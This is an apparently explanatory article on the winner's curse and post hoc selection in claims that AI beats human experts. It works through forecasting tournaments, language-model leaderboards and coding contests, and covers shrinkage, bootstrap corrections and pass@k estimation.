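# Winner's curse and post hoc selection in claims that AI beats human experts

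## What is compared when AI is said to beat experts

A claim that an AI system beats human experts rests on two scores, one for the AI and one for the people. Whoever makes the comparison has to choose the AI system, the experts, the questions, and the method of scoring the answers. Making any of these choices after seeing results that depend on it is post hoc selection, and it will bias the comparison towards the AI or the humans, depending on the choice. The best-known effect of this kind is the winner's curse, in which the top scorer on a test tends to be less good than its score suggests because luck helped it come first.

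Forecasting produced a clear example in September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup. The forecasting website Metaculus runs this contest every season, and both people and programs can enter by assigning probabilities to future events. The Hindustan Times, in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), noted that no AI had won the Cup before. Momčilović's article in the Serbian press was titled *Istorijski poraz čovečanstva* ("Historic defeat of humanity", 2026). Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

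Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots from May to August. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the first four places. A reader could therefore correctly conclude that AI had beaten the humans, that the two sides were level, or that four humans had beaten every machine. The results differ because the comparisons put different competitors on each side and scored them differently. Timing does not explain the difference, since Metaculus schedules its bot tournaments to coincide with the Cup.

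### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives scores of 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

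For its matches between professionals and bots Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which compares two forecasters on questions that both answered. It builds on logarithms. On a yes-or-no question it comes to

100 × ln(*a* / *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. Zero means equal accuracy. If the bots gave 60% to the eventual outcome and the professionals 70%, the bots score about −15 on that question. An average of −0.26 is therefore tiny: it is roughly what the bots would get by giving 69.8% to each outcome when the professionals gave 70%.

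The Brier and logarithmic rules penalize overconfident forecasts differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98. The second forecaster's logarithmic score is 230 points worse, enough to erase a small lead built up over a hundred questions.

### The four choices

One side of the comparison is the AI entrant. An entrant here is any system, version, prompt or person whose score could have been the one reported, and there are usually more of them than you would guess from a headline. The summer tournament had 274 bots. The ten-bot team scored −0.26 against the professionals, but when Wilson pooled all 274 bots into one team, it scored −12.08 against the same professionals, which is like giving 62% to each outcome that occurred when the professionals gave 70%. Even a single developer can have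 dozens of entrants. In spring, Metaculus compared 65 of its own bots, which shared a prompt and differed mainly in the underlying model. In the Cup, "the AI" is whichever bot finishes highest, and nobody names it beforehand.

Claims that AI beats experts also differ in their comparator, meaning the person, group or summary of people the AI is measured against. One Metaculus bot, built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, which put it in the top 3% when compared with all 1,130 human participants. But *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it among the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, where 33rd place is in the lower half. The same performance could fairly be described as better than 97% of human forecasters or as worse than the typical committed forecaster.

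The choice of questions can matter as much. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for comparing AI with superforecasters, has two kinds. Dataset questions are generated automatically from time series such as economic statistics and share prices, while market questions come from prediction platforms. AI systems drew level with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. According to the institute's July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, no system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions until later, and the institute regards these as in some ways the better test. In the meantime, whether AI had caught up depended on which kind of question was used for the comparison.

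Metaculus's spring results can be broken down in the same way. The bot team was behind overall, at −1.25, and on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but it led by 3.47 on numeric questions. Someone who saw this breakdown and then claimed that AI beats professionals at numeric forecasting would be citing a correct figure, but it would be weak evidence, because there were only 21 numeric questions and they would have been singled out for their favorable result. Metaculus advised against giving these breakdowns much weight.

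The result of a comparison also depends on how forecasts are scored and aggregated. In the same spring match, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the 99 shared questions. If each team had been equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would occur about one time in a hundred. The humans clearly won by number of questions, but the average scores were close because the bots tended to win by larger margins. Both measures are valid, since the first counts how often a team was closer and the second also counts how much closer, but someone who knew both results could pick the one that suited them. Even the choice between total and average score can greatly change an entrant's rank. A bot named futuresearch answered 51 of the spring tournament's 297 questions and finished 41st on total points, though its average would have put it in the top five.

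Aggregation means combining several answers into one. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts. The median of a group of good forecasters is usually more accurate than most of its members, so it matters whether both sides of a comparison are aggregated. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compared a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That choice favours the humans, so selection and design do not always help the AI.

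### How much of a score is luck

Suppose an AI system would get 70% right if it answered endlessly many yes-or-no questions of the same kind. That is its true performance, which nobody can observe. If it answers 100 of these questions, its observed score is its true performance plus chance error, and might be 76%.

The standard error measures how much an observed score typically differs from the true performance. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.76 × 0.24/100), or about 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, here from roughly 68% to 84%. About 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true performance, and this one does, since the true performance is 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so noise falls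 more slowly than people expect as a test gets longer.

If the system answers another hundred questions, the best prediction is 70%, because the six points of good luck are not expected to recur. This is regression to the mean. In practice nobody knows the system's true accuracy, but the scores of similar systems allow a sensible guess. If those systems average 66%, and their true performances vary about as widely as the chance errors do, then on average half of any lead over that average is luck. This system scored 10 points above the average, so its expected score next time is about 71%. Luck accounts for a larger share of the lead when true performance varies less or the test has fewer questions.

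The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck can strongly affect the rankings. Alexander stressed this in an earlier essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and gave a rough illustration. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring Cup were again among the ten best humans in the interim summer standings, though part of that drop may have other causes, such as people skipping a season. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, called such tournament results "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests. He wrote that in August, when bots held five of the Cup's top ten places. He works with a company whose bot had come third in spring, so he had no obvious motive to play the results down.

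Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead of 0.26, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than nine seasons out of ten. This implies a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% interval running from the bots being about 6.5 points worse to about 6 points better. People call this a statistical tie, but it shows only that the test could not separate the teams, not that they are equal. Metaculus made the same point about its spring result, where the interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

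### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea of the winner's curse comes from the oil business. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971) while trying to explain why companies had earned so little on offshore leases in the Gulf of Mexico. A tract of seabed holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but the bidders do not know how much, and each relies on its own geologists. Suppose a tract is worth $10 million and five companies estimate its value at $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14 million. The average estimate is correct, but the company with the $14 million estimate is likely to bid the most. If it bids close to its estimate, it wins the lease and loses money.

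The auction picks out the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high even if no geologist is biased. More rivals make the overestimate larger, because the highest of twenty estimates will tend to be further off than the highest of five. The three engineers therefore advised companies to bid well below their own estimates, and to bid lower still when they faced more competitors or had poorer information than the others.

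Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the winner's curse can occur without an auction. In decision analysis, someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased on its own, the value of the chosen option will on average fall short of its estimate.

The decision may still have been right. When the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is the best bet, but it is a mistake to believe the estimate itself. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to move it further when it is less reliable. This is the same adjustment that turned 76% into 71% above. The reasoning also applies when the options are AI systems and the estimates are their observed scores. It makes sense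 for someone who needs a forecasting bot to choose the one at the top of the leaderboard, but not to quote its score there as the accuracy they will get.

### Leakage and unlike working conditions

Two other faults can spoil a comparison even when all four choices are fixed in advance. One is leakage, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in the AI's training data. Forecasting is prone to leakage because testing a model on past events is quick and easy, and the training data may include the outcomes. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this by asking about future events, and Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so that the bots could not copy them.

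An AI and an expert work under different conditions when they differ in time, tools, information or number of attempts. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, but bots cannot always open web pages that a person can read easily. Whether such a difference is a flaw in the comparison depends on the claim. The bot's speed is part of what a company is paying for, so it should count when the claim is that the company would get better forecasts from the bot. But the extra research is a problem for the claim that the bot has better judgment than the expert given the same evidence, because it gives the bot more evidence.

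The overestimate that comes from picking the luckiest entrant shrinks as the test gets longer, and testing that entrant on fresh questions will expose it. A longer test won't correct for leakage if the added questions have also leaked, or for a difference in working conditions that persists across questions.

Selection can also occur in tests that guard against leakage. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not made public, so the systems were very unlikely to have seen them. Each system got one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees marked the answers double blind. But someone who saw the marks and then quoted only the best of the five systems would still be selecting the winner post hoc.

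## Why the best-scoring AI system is overestimated

Suppose the five systems that attempted First Proof's ten problems had been equally good, each with an even chance of solving any problem and no tendency to succeed on the same ones. Each would solve five problems on average, but the highest of the five scores would average nearly seven. The difference would be entirely due to luck. Its size depends on the number of systems, the number of problems, how much the systems tend to succeed on the same problems, and how much they differ in ability.

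### The best of several equal systems

Give each of *K* entrants the same true performance, μ, and the same standard error, *s*. Each observed score is then roughly μ + *s* × *Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The entrant with the largest draw wins, so

expected winning score = μ + *s* × *e*(*K*),

where *e*(*K*) is the expected value of the largest of *K* draws.

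With two entrants, the larger draw equals the average of the two draws plus half the distance between them. The expected average is zero and the expected distance is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so *e*(2) is about 0.56. With more entrants, the chance that all *K* independent draws fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)^*K*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw does. A computer can work out the expected maximum from that distribution.

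| Entrants, *K* | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*(*K*) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The first few entrants inflate the winning score the most. Going from one entrant to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

Suppose 50 systems that would each get 70% right in the long run are tested on 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The winner's expected score is 2.25 standard errors, or 10.3 points, above 70%, which is about 80%. If human experts have a true accuracy of 75%, the best AI seems to beat them by five points, although every system is actually five points worse. Each system has about an 11% chance of scoring above 75%, so with 50 independent tries, at least one would do so more than 99% of the time.

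Real entrants share much of their luck, though. Many forecasting bots run on the same few language models, and a question that misleads one will often mislead the rest. We can split each entrant's chance error into a part common to all of them and a part of its own. The common part lifts or lowers the whole field together, so it has no effect on who wins. If the errors of any two entrants have correlation ρ, the individual part has a standard deviation of *s*√(1 − ρ), and only this part is open to selection:

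expected excess = *s* × √(1 − ρ) × *e*(*K*).

With a correlation of 0.8, the excess falls from 10.3 points to 4.6. The winner then averages 74.6%, just below the experts, so on average it no longer falsely appears to beat them. In any single test, luck shared by all the systems can still shift their scores by about four points, which would put the winner ahead of the experts roughly four times in ten. This is ordinary sampling error, which is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them.

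### More questions and unequal systems

A test four times as long halves the standard error and so halves the excess. With independent errors, the winner of the 50 equal systems would score 80.3% on 100 questions, 75.2% on 400 and 72.6% on 1,600. Getting the excess below one point would take more than 10,000 questions.

The winner's lucky surplus, counted in correct answers instead of percentages, grows with the length of the test, but more slowly than the test does. It is about 10 answers on the 100-question test and about 21 on the 400-question test. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, showed that for equal entrants the first quarter of a long test generates half of the total surplus. They treat each further question as an option, because someone who can wait for one more result before naming the winner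 has an advantage over someone who must choose now. That advantage is largest when the entrants are level and disappears once a leader is so far ahead that no single question could change the order.

True differences between entrants shrink the excess as well. For two systems there is an exact formula when the errors are normal. Let *d* be the gap between their true performances and τ the standard error of the difference between their scores. The winner's expected excess over its own true performance is

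τ × φ(*d*/τ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. At a gap of zero this is 0.40τ. A true gap of 2τ leaves about an eighth of that, and a gap of 3τ leaves about a hundredth.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that closely match the formula. In each simulation, two models attempted 500 pass-or-fail tasks. When their true pass rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was too high by about 1.25 percentage points on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, the winner's score was too high by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on average.

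A field of many systems usually lies between these cases. If the 50 systems' true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the chance errors, the winner's accuracy is overestimated by about 7.3 points, compared with 10.3 if all the systems are equally accurate. With the same chance errors, the overestimate can't be larger than in the equal case, because the winner's chance error can't exceed the highest in the field.

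### Why the winning score is too high even for the best system

Someone might defend a leaderboard's top score by saying that it describes what the best AI can do, whichever system that happens to be. The defense fails. On average,

winning score ≥ true performance of the best system ≥ true performance of the system chosen.

The proof assumes only that each entrant's score equals its true performance on average. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or independent. Call the truly best system B. The winning score is never below B's score, because B is one of the entrants. B's score averages out to its true performance, so the winning score must average at least that much, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because no system, including the chosen one, has a higher true performance than B. De la Pena and colleagues give the same ordering for unequal entrants.

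In the field of 50 unequal systems, the expected winning score is about 84.6%. The best system's true accuracy is about 80.3%, but the winner's is about 77.3%, because the highest scorer is often not the best system. If experts are 75% accurate, it would be correct to say that the winner is better, but its published lead would be nearly ten points when its real lead is a little over two.

### An overestimate is different from a false positive

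People often confuse this bias with the problem of multiple comparisons, in which some of many tests look significant by chance. Suppose that 50 systems are exactly as good as the experts, and a researcher tests each one for superiority at the 5% level. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one system passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. This problem affects the yes-or-no verdict on whether a system beats the experts, and the standard remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.1% here.

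The stricter threshold doesn't correct the overestimate in the winner's score and can make it larger. On 100 questions, with the experts at 75%, a system would need about 88% to pass. A system with a true accuracy of 80% can pass only by luck, and when it does, its score overstates its accuracy by at least about eight points. It does beat the experts, but the reported margin is much too large. A claim that an AI beats experts usually includes both a verdict and a margin, so researchers have to deal with both problems.

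### How large the effect is on real leaderboards

Xu and colleagues measured the winner's curse on public leaderboards for language models. Their main case is the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. It had 173 entrants, each a model together with the software that runs it. Two entrants tied for first place at 79.2%. The winner's curse inflated that score by an estimated 0.9 points, so the corrected score is 78.3%.

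The formula for equal, independent entrants would have given an excess of close to five points. The standard error of a 79.2% score on 500 tasks is 1.8 points, and the formula multiplies it by *e*(173), which is about 2.7. The real figure is much lower because the actual entrants range from poor to excellent and tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Both joint leaders ran on the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus.

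Even an inflation of 0.9 points is large compared with the gains that people celebrate on such leaderboards. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 gains were smaller than 0.9. Those seven may still reflect real improvements. The 0.9 points applies to the leaders in February 2026, and each earlier record also benefited from luck, so part of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But a gain of half a point is poor evidence of a better system.

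The method behind the estimate is a bootstrap, which imitates new tests by drawing questions at random from the old one. For SWE-bench Verified it goes like this:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all 173 results for each task together.
2. Score and rank the entrants on this smaller test.
3. Take the winner's score on the smaller test and subtract the same entrant's score on all 500 tasks.
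4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), because a smaller test has more noise than the full one, and subtract the result from the published top score.

Keeping each task's results together preserves the luck that entrants share, so there is no need to estimate a correlation. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 tasks, treats the observed gaps between entrants as real, although some are luck, so the leader changes too rarely across resamples. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise that obscures those gaps, but it can also obscure real ones. In the simulation with two models 10 points apart, the true excess was practically zero, but the standard setting still subtracted 0.18 points, and draws of about 40 tasks subtracted 0.82.

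The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. The joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entrant came first in 26.4%. Each leader's 80% range ran from first to sixth place. Xu and colleagues group entrants whose ranges all share at least one rank. The leading group on SWE-bench Verified had 13 members, or 29 with 99% ranges.

They repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score ran from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded one point on seven of them. Six of the 14 show the pattern:

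| Benchmark | Tasks | Entrants | Top score (%) | Adjusted (%) | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

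Short tests lead to more overestimation of the best score than tests with many entrants do. Tau2 Airline, a simulated customer-service test, had only seven entrants but needed an adjustment of three points, while AlpacaEval 2 had 208 entrants and needed about half a point. This fits the formula, in which the adjustment rises directly with the standard error, which is larger on short tests, and only weakly with the number of entrants.

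The method assumes that the set of entrants is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one population. Independence is doubtful for SWE-bench because tasks from the same repository resemble each other. In a robustness check that accounted for repositories, the adjustment ranged only from 1.12 to 1.20 points, though these values were all somewhat above the headline 0.9. The mathematical proof also assumes that entrants fall into groups with exactly equal true performance and clear gaps between groups, which is a simplification.

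Two checks suggest that the correction works on average. In the first, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the entrants on one half and rescoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because scores from half the tasks are noisier. In the second, they simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each entrant's true performance. The correction reduced the average overestimate of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

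The correction is much less effective for any single winner. In the simulation, the typical error (root mean square) in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes the upward bias but not the rest of the noise.

### Entrants that never appear on the leaderboard

All these calculations depend on the number of systems entered, which may be higher than the public list shows. A developer who tries 20 prompts on the test questions and submits the best one has in effect entered 20 systems, but the leaderboard shows only one.

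Singh and colleagues documented this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high because of selection alone. Variants of one model probably have correlated errors and may also differ in quality, both of which would reduce this overestimate.

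A correction that uses only public results can't account for private attempts that went unreported. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases that their method does not address. If every developer submits the best of many private attempts, scores rise across the whole leaderboard, and comparing the entrants with each other will not reveal the increase. Comparisons with human experts are distorted more than comparisons between AI systems, because the experts have usually taken the test only once.

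### Correcting the winner's score

When all the results are available, the simplest correction is shrinkage, which Smith and Winkler recommended. It moves each score towards the average of the field, by an amount estimated from the spread of the scores. The variance of the observed scores is roughly the variance of true performance plus *s*², so subtracting *s*² gives an estimate of how much the entrants' true performance varies. In the first example, the 50 scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, no more than chance produces, so the winner's 80% would shrink to 70%. In the unequal field, the standard deviation would be about 6.5 points. Half of that variance is due to chance, so a winning score of 84.6% would shrink halfway to the average, to 77.3%, which is correct.

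If the assumed distribution of true performance is correct, a shrunken estimate needs no further adjustment for selecting the top scorer. But entrants rarely come from a single population. In Metaculus's summer tournament, the ten-bot team was almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was far behind. Shrinking the score of a leading company's bot towards the average of such a field would probably underestimate the bot. Bots with similar resources and track records would be a better reference group, but someone has to choose that group, preferably before seeing the scores.

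*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives another correction, which accounts for the fact that the system won and requires no assumption about the spread of true performance. In the simplest case, the errors are independent and the standard error is known, here 4.6 points. If the winner scored 80% and the runner-up 79%, the winner had to score above 79% to win. The corrected estimate is the true performance for which 80% would be the median of the winner's possible scores above 79%. This estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

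The estimate for the winner depends heavily on its lead. It is about 79% when the runner-up scores 75%, but about 66% when the runner-up scores 79%, because a narrow lead is what one would expect if luck had only just put the winner ahead. An estimate that falls 13 points when the runner-up gains four is hard to use, and its confidence intervals can be very wide when the top scores are close. Andrews and colleagues therefore also developed hybrid intervals, which are usually shorter and guarantee accuracy on average over the possible winners instead of for each one separately. If more questions can still be run, testing the chosen system on new ones avoids these difficulties.

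### The Metaculus Cup

The Cup meets most of the conditions for a strong winner's curse. It has a large field and about 50 questions, the same number as the two benchmarks with the largest adjustments. The effective field is smaller, because the Cup ranks entrants by total points and someone who skips most questions has little chance of winning. But *e*(*K*) falls much less than the field does, from about 3.3 for all 1,130 participants to about 2.3 for spring's 54 committed forecasters.

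A different forecast on one question could reverse a small lead in the Cup. When de Neufville recorded the summer standings on August 20, a bot named laertes was first with 661 points, and the best human, benshindel, had 621. Metaculus scores the Cup logarithmically, so a forecaster gains about 40 points on one question by giving 75% instead of 50% to the outcome that occurs.

Repeat performances give a rough idea of how much the rankings reflect skill. If 50 equally skilled regulars had all entered both seasons, luck alone would, on average, put two of the first season's top ten back in the top ten in the second. Partway through summer, two of the top humans from spring were repeating their performance. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that two of the bots from spring's top ten were doing so too. Preseen, a forecasting company, had a bot in third place in spring, and its entry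 Preseen-Chestnut was 40th at that point in summer. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that one of Metaculus's own bots, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 37th to 23rd between two Cups in 2025.

The winning bot's score is therefore a poor estimate of its skill. The Cup is more informative about whether bots as a group now belong at the top. If ten of 60 equally good regulars were bots, a bot would finish first one time in six, but bots would take both of the top two places, as they did in September, only about one time in 40. Shared luck among the bots would make this more likely, and nobody outside Metaculus knows how many serious bots there were. But the top humans were also lucky, probably as the best of a larger pool, and the bots still finished above them.

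The trend over several seasons is harder to attribute to luck. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a repost of a press article, the best bot in the Cup that ended in June 2025 came 25th, and the best bot in the next Cup came eighth. Wilson warned at the time that the later Cup had only 60 questions and mostly amateur contestants. A bot then came third in spring 2026, and bots came first and second that summer. Metaculus's forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, so the win came earlier than they expected but was not astonishing.

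### When the winner's curse is too small to matter

A quick check is to compare the AI's lead over the experts with the worst-case overestimate, *s* × *e*(*K*). For 173 entrants on 500 questions, with scores near 80%, the worst case is about five points. A 15-point lead would still be large after subtracting that, but a two-point lead would need a proper correction. *K* must include private variants and discarded prompts, though a rough guess is often enough because *e*(*K*) grows slowly. Going from 173 entrants to 1,000 raises the worst case only from 4.9 points to 5.9.

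The winner's curse is also smaller when one system is well ahead of the others, because that system would win on almost any set of questions. On Tau2 Telecom, another customer-service benchmark, Xu and colleagues put the leader alone in the top group and lowered its score only from 98.25% to 98.07%, even though the test had just 114 tasks.

Sometimes the side with fewer entrants wins anyway. In Wilson's individual ranking for the summer, ten professionals competed against 274 bots and took six of the top ten places, including the first four. The bots had many more chances to produce a lucky high score. Many of them were too weak to win even with luck, which reduces that advantage, but selecting the highest scorers can hardly explain why the smaller group won.

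## Counting the best of several attempts in coding

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one AI system can write a hundred different programs for the same problem. If an evaluator grades all hundred and reports only the best, each program is in effect a separate entrant, and the reported score is too high for the same reason a leaderboard winner's is. But human programmers also write several versions and keep the one that works, which is accepted practice, so whether reporting the best attempt is fair depends on how that attempt is chosen.

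A system can choose among its attempts by running them on tests it has written, or by using a score that a contest shows to every competitor. Such a choice is part of the system's ability because these signals are available in real use. Using the hidden answer key to choose is hindsight, since a person who needs the program doesn't have the key.

### From pass@1 to pass@k

The usual measure of coding success is pass@1, the chance that a single program from the system passes all the hidden tests. The chance that at least one of *k* programs passes is pass@*k*. If each program has a 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others, then

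pass@10 = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

A user needs one program, though, so something has to pick it from the ten. A random pick is correct 20% of the time. Suppose a selector finds a correct program in 60% of the cases where one exists. The system then delivers a correct program about 54% of the time (0.6 × 89%). A programmer who gets 70% of such problems right would seem to trail the AI by 19 points if compared with the 89% figure, but would be 16 points ahead of what the system delivers.

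Selection is close to perfect for some kinds of work. A proof checker rejects every invalid formal proof, so a system that writes ten proofs can deliver the full 89%. Ordinary programs are harder to choose between because the available tests cover only some of the cases that matter.

The 89% also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the system. If it always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is still 20%, but so is its pass@10. Evaluators therefore have to estimate pass@*k* problem by problem. They generate *n* programs, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

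pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why this estimate is right on average, while the obvious shortcut of putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives answers that are too low. With 20 programs and a true success rate of 20%, the shortcut averages about 83% instead of 89%. If two of the 20 happen to be correct it gives 65%, and if six are correct it gives 97%, so bad luck lowers the estimate more than good luck raises it.

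On tasks with a graded score, the equivalent of pass@*k* is best-of-*k*, the highest of *k* scores. Published results don't always make clear whether they reflect one attempt or the best of several. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI gave its models five tries to generate a patch for each SWE-bench Verified task, and marked the task wrong if all five failed. The result is close to pass@1 if "failed" means that the model produced no usable patch, but it is pass@5 if "failed" means that the patches failed the hidden tests.

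### How much of the gain a selector keeps

The same OpenAI paper gives an unusually clear measurement of the gap between selecting attempts by usable signals and selecting them in hindsight. The measurement uses the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and they keep their best score on each part of a problem.

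OpenAI's system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs per problem and chose 50 to submit, using the public tests, tests the model wrote itself, and a scoring function trained for the purpose. It scored 213 points, in the middle of the human field. Fifty random candidates would have scored 156 on average, and all 10,000 together would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. The selection method therefore gained 57 of the 206 points between submitting 50 at random and submitting all 10,000, a little over a quarter. The 362 indicated what the model could produce, and a later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions. But the 362 was not evidence that o1-ioi could beat a human gold medalist limited to 50 submissions.

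Selectors have improved a lot since then. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their official scores to write the next batch. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. On the IOI 2025 problems, this did almost as well as grading 200 separate programs and keeping the best result on each part.

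| System and test | No selection | Usable signal | Hidden grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 (points out of 600) | 156 | 213 | 362 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, IOI 2025 (points out of 600) | 304 | 502 | 505 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, OWE-Bench (%) | 54.6 | about 61 | 68.3 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 156 points come from 50 random submissions, while the 304 come from a single program per problem. The 502 required up to five times as many programs as the 505. The official scores are also available only in contests, since an engineer at work has no judge who runs each draft on the hidden test cases and reports the result.

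*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that situation. It gave AI agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents could see some test cases while they worked, and hidden cases determined the final score. Each model tried every task eight times. Keeping the attempt with the best hidden score added 14 to 18 points for the seven strongest models. Choosing by the agent's development score, which came from the visible cases, kept about half of that gain. The "about 61" in the table comes from applying that one-half figure to Claude Fable 5.2. Development scores helped pick a good attempt but predicted the final score poorly, because models scored 18 points lower on average on the hidden cases than on the visible ones.

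### Comparisons at equal time

Evaluators can also give AI agents and human experts the same total time. The best-known example is RE-Bench (2024), in which the evaluation organization METR compared the two on the same machine-learning research tasks. *K-Bench* (2026) recounts that the agents outscored the experts at two hours but fell behind them at eight, because the experts gained more from the extra time.

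METR let an agent's total time be split into several shorter runs and kept the best score, so eight hours could mean sixteen half-hour runs. This is fair when the agent can run the scoring program itself, since it could then have picked its best run without help. But nothing learned in one run carries over to the next, while a person in the eighth hour knows what failed in the first. By the expected-maximum formula, going from four independent runs to sixteen raises the best score by only about 0.7 standard deviations, so agents used this way should gain slowly from a longer time budget.

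Newer agents make better use of long runs than those of 2024 did. Cole and colleagues ran six models on OWE-Bench at time limits from 1/128 of the full allowance upwards, and every model scored higher with more time. On five tasks, raising the limit from half to full added ten points to the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's models led when time was short, and Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit. OWE-Bench has no human baseline, so we can't tell from it at what time limit experts would now overtake the agents, if they would at all.

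*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. It compared each person's result with the average of three builds by Claude Opus 4.8. Neither side was consistently ahead, although the AI trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. Averaging the AI's builds avoids best-of-*k*, but the average covers only successful builds, which favors the AI. Comparing the AI with the stronger of two people, however, favors the humans. The participants could also use Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant, so the benchmark compared the model working alone with people working with the same model.

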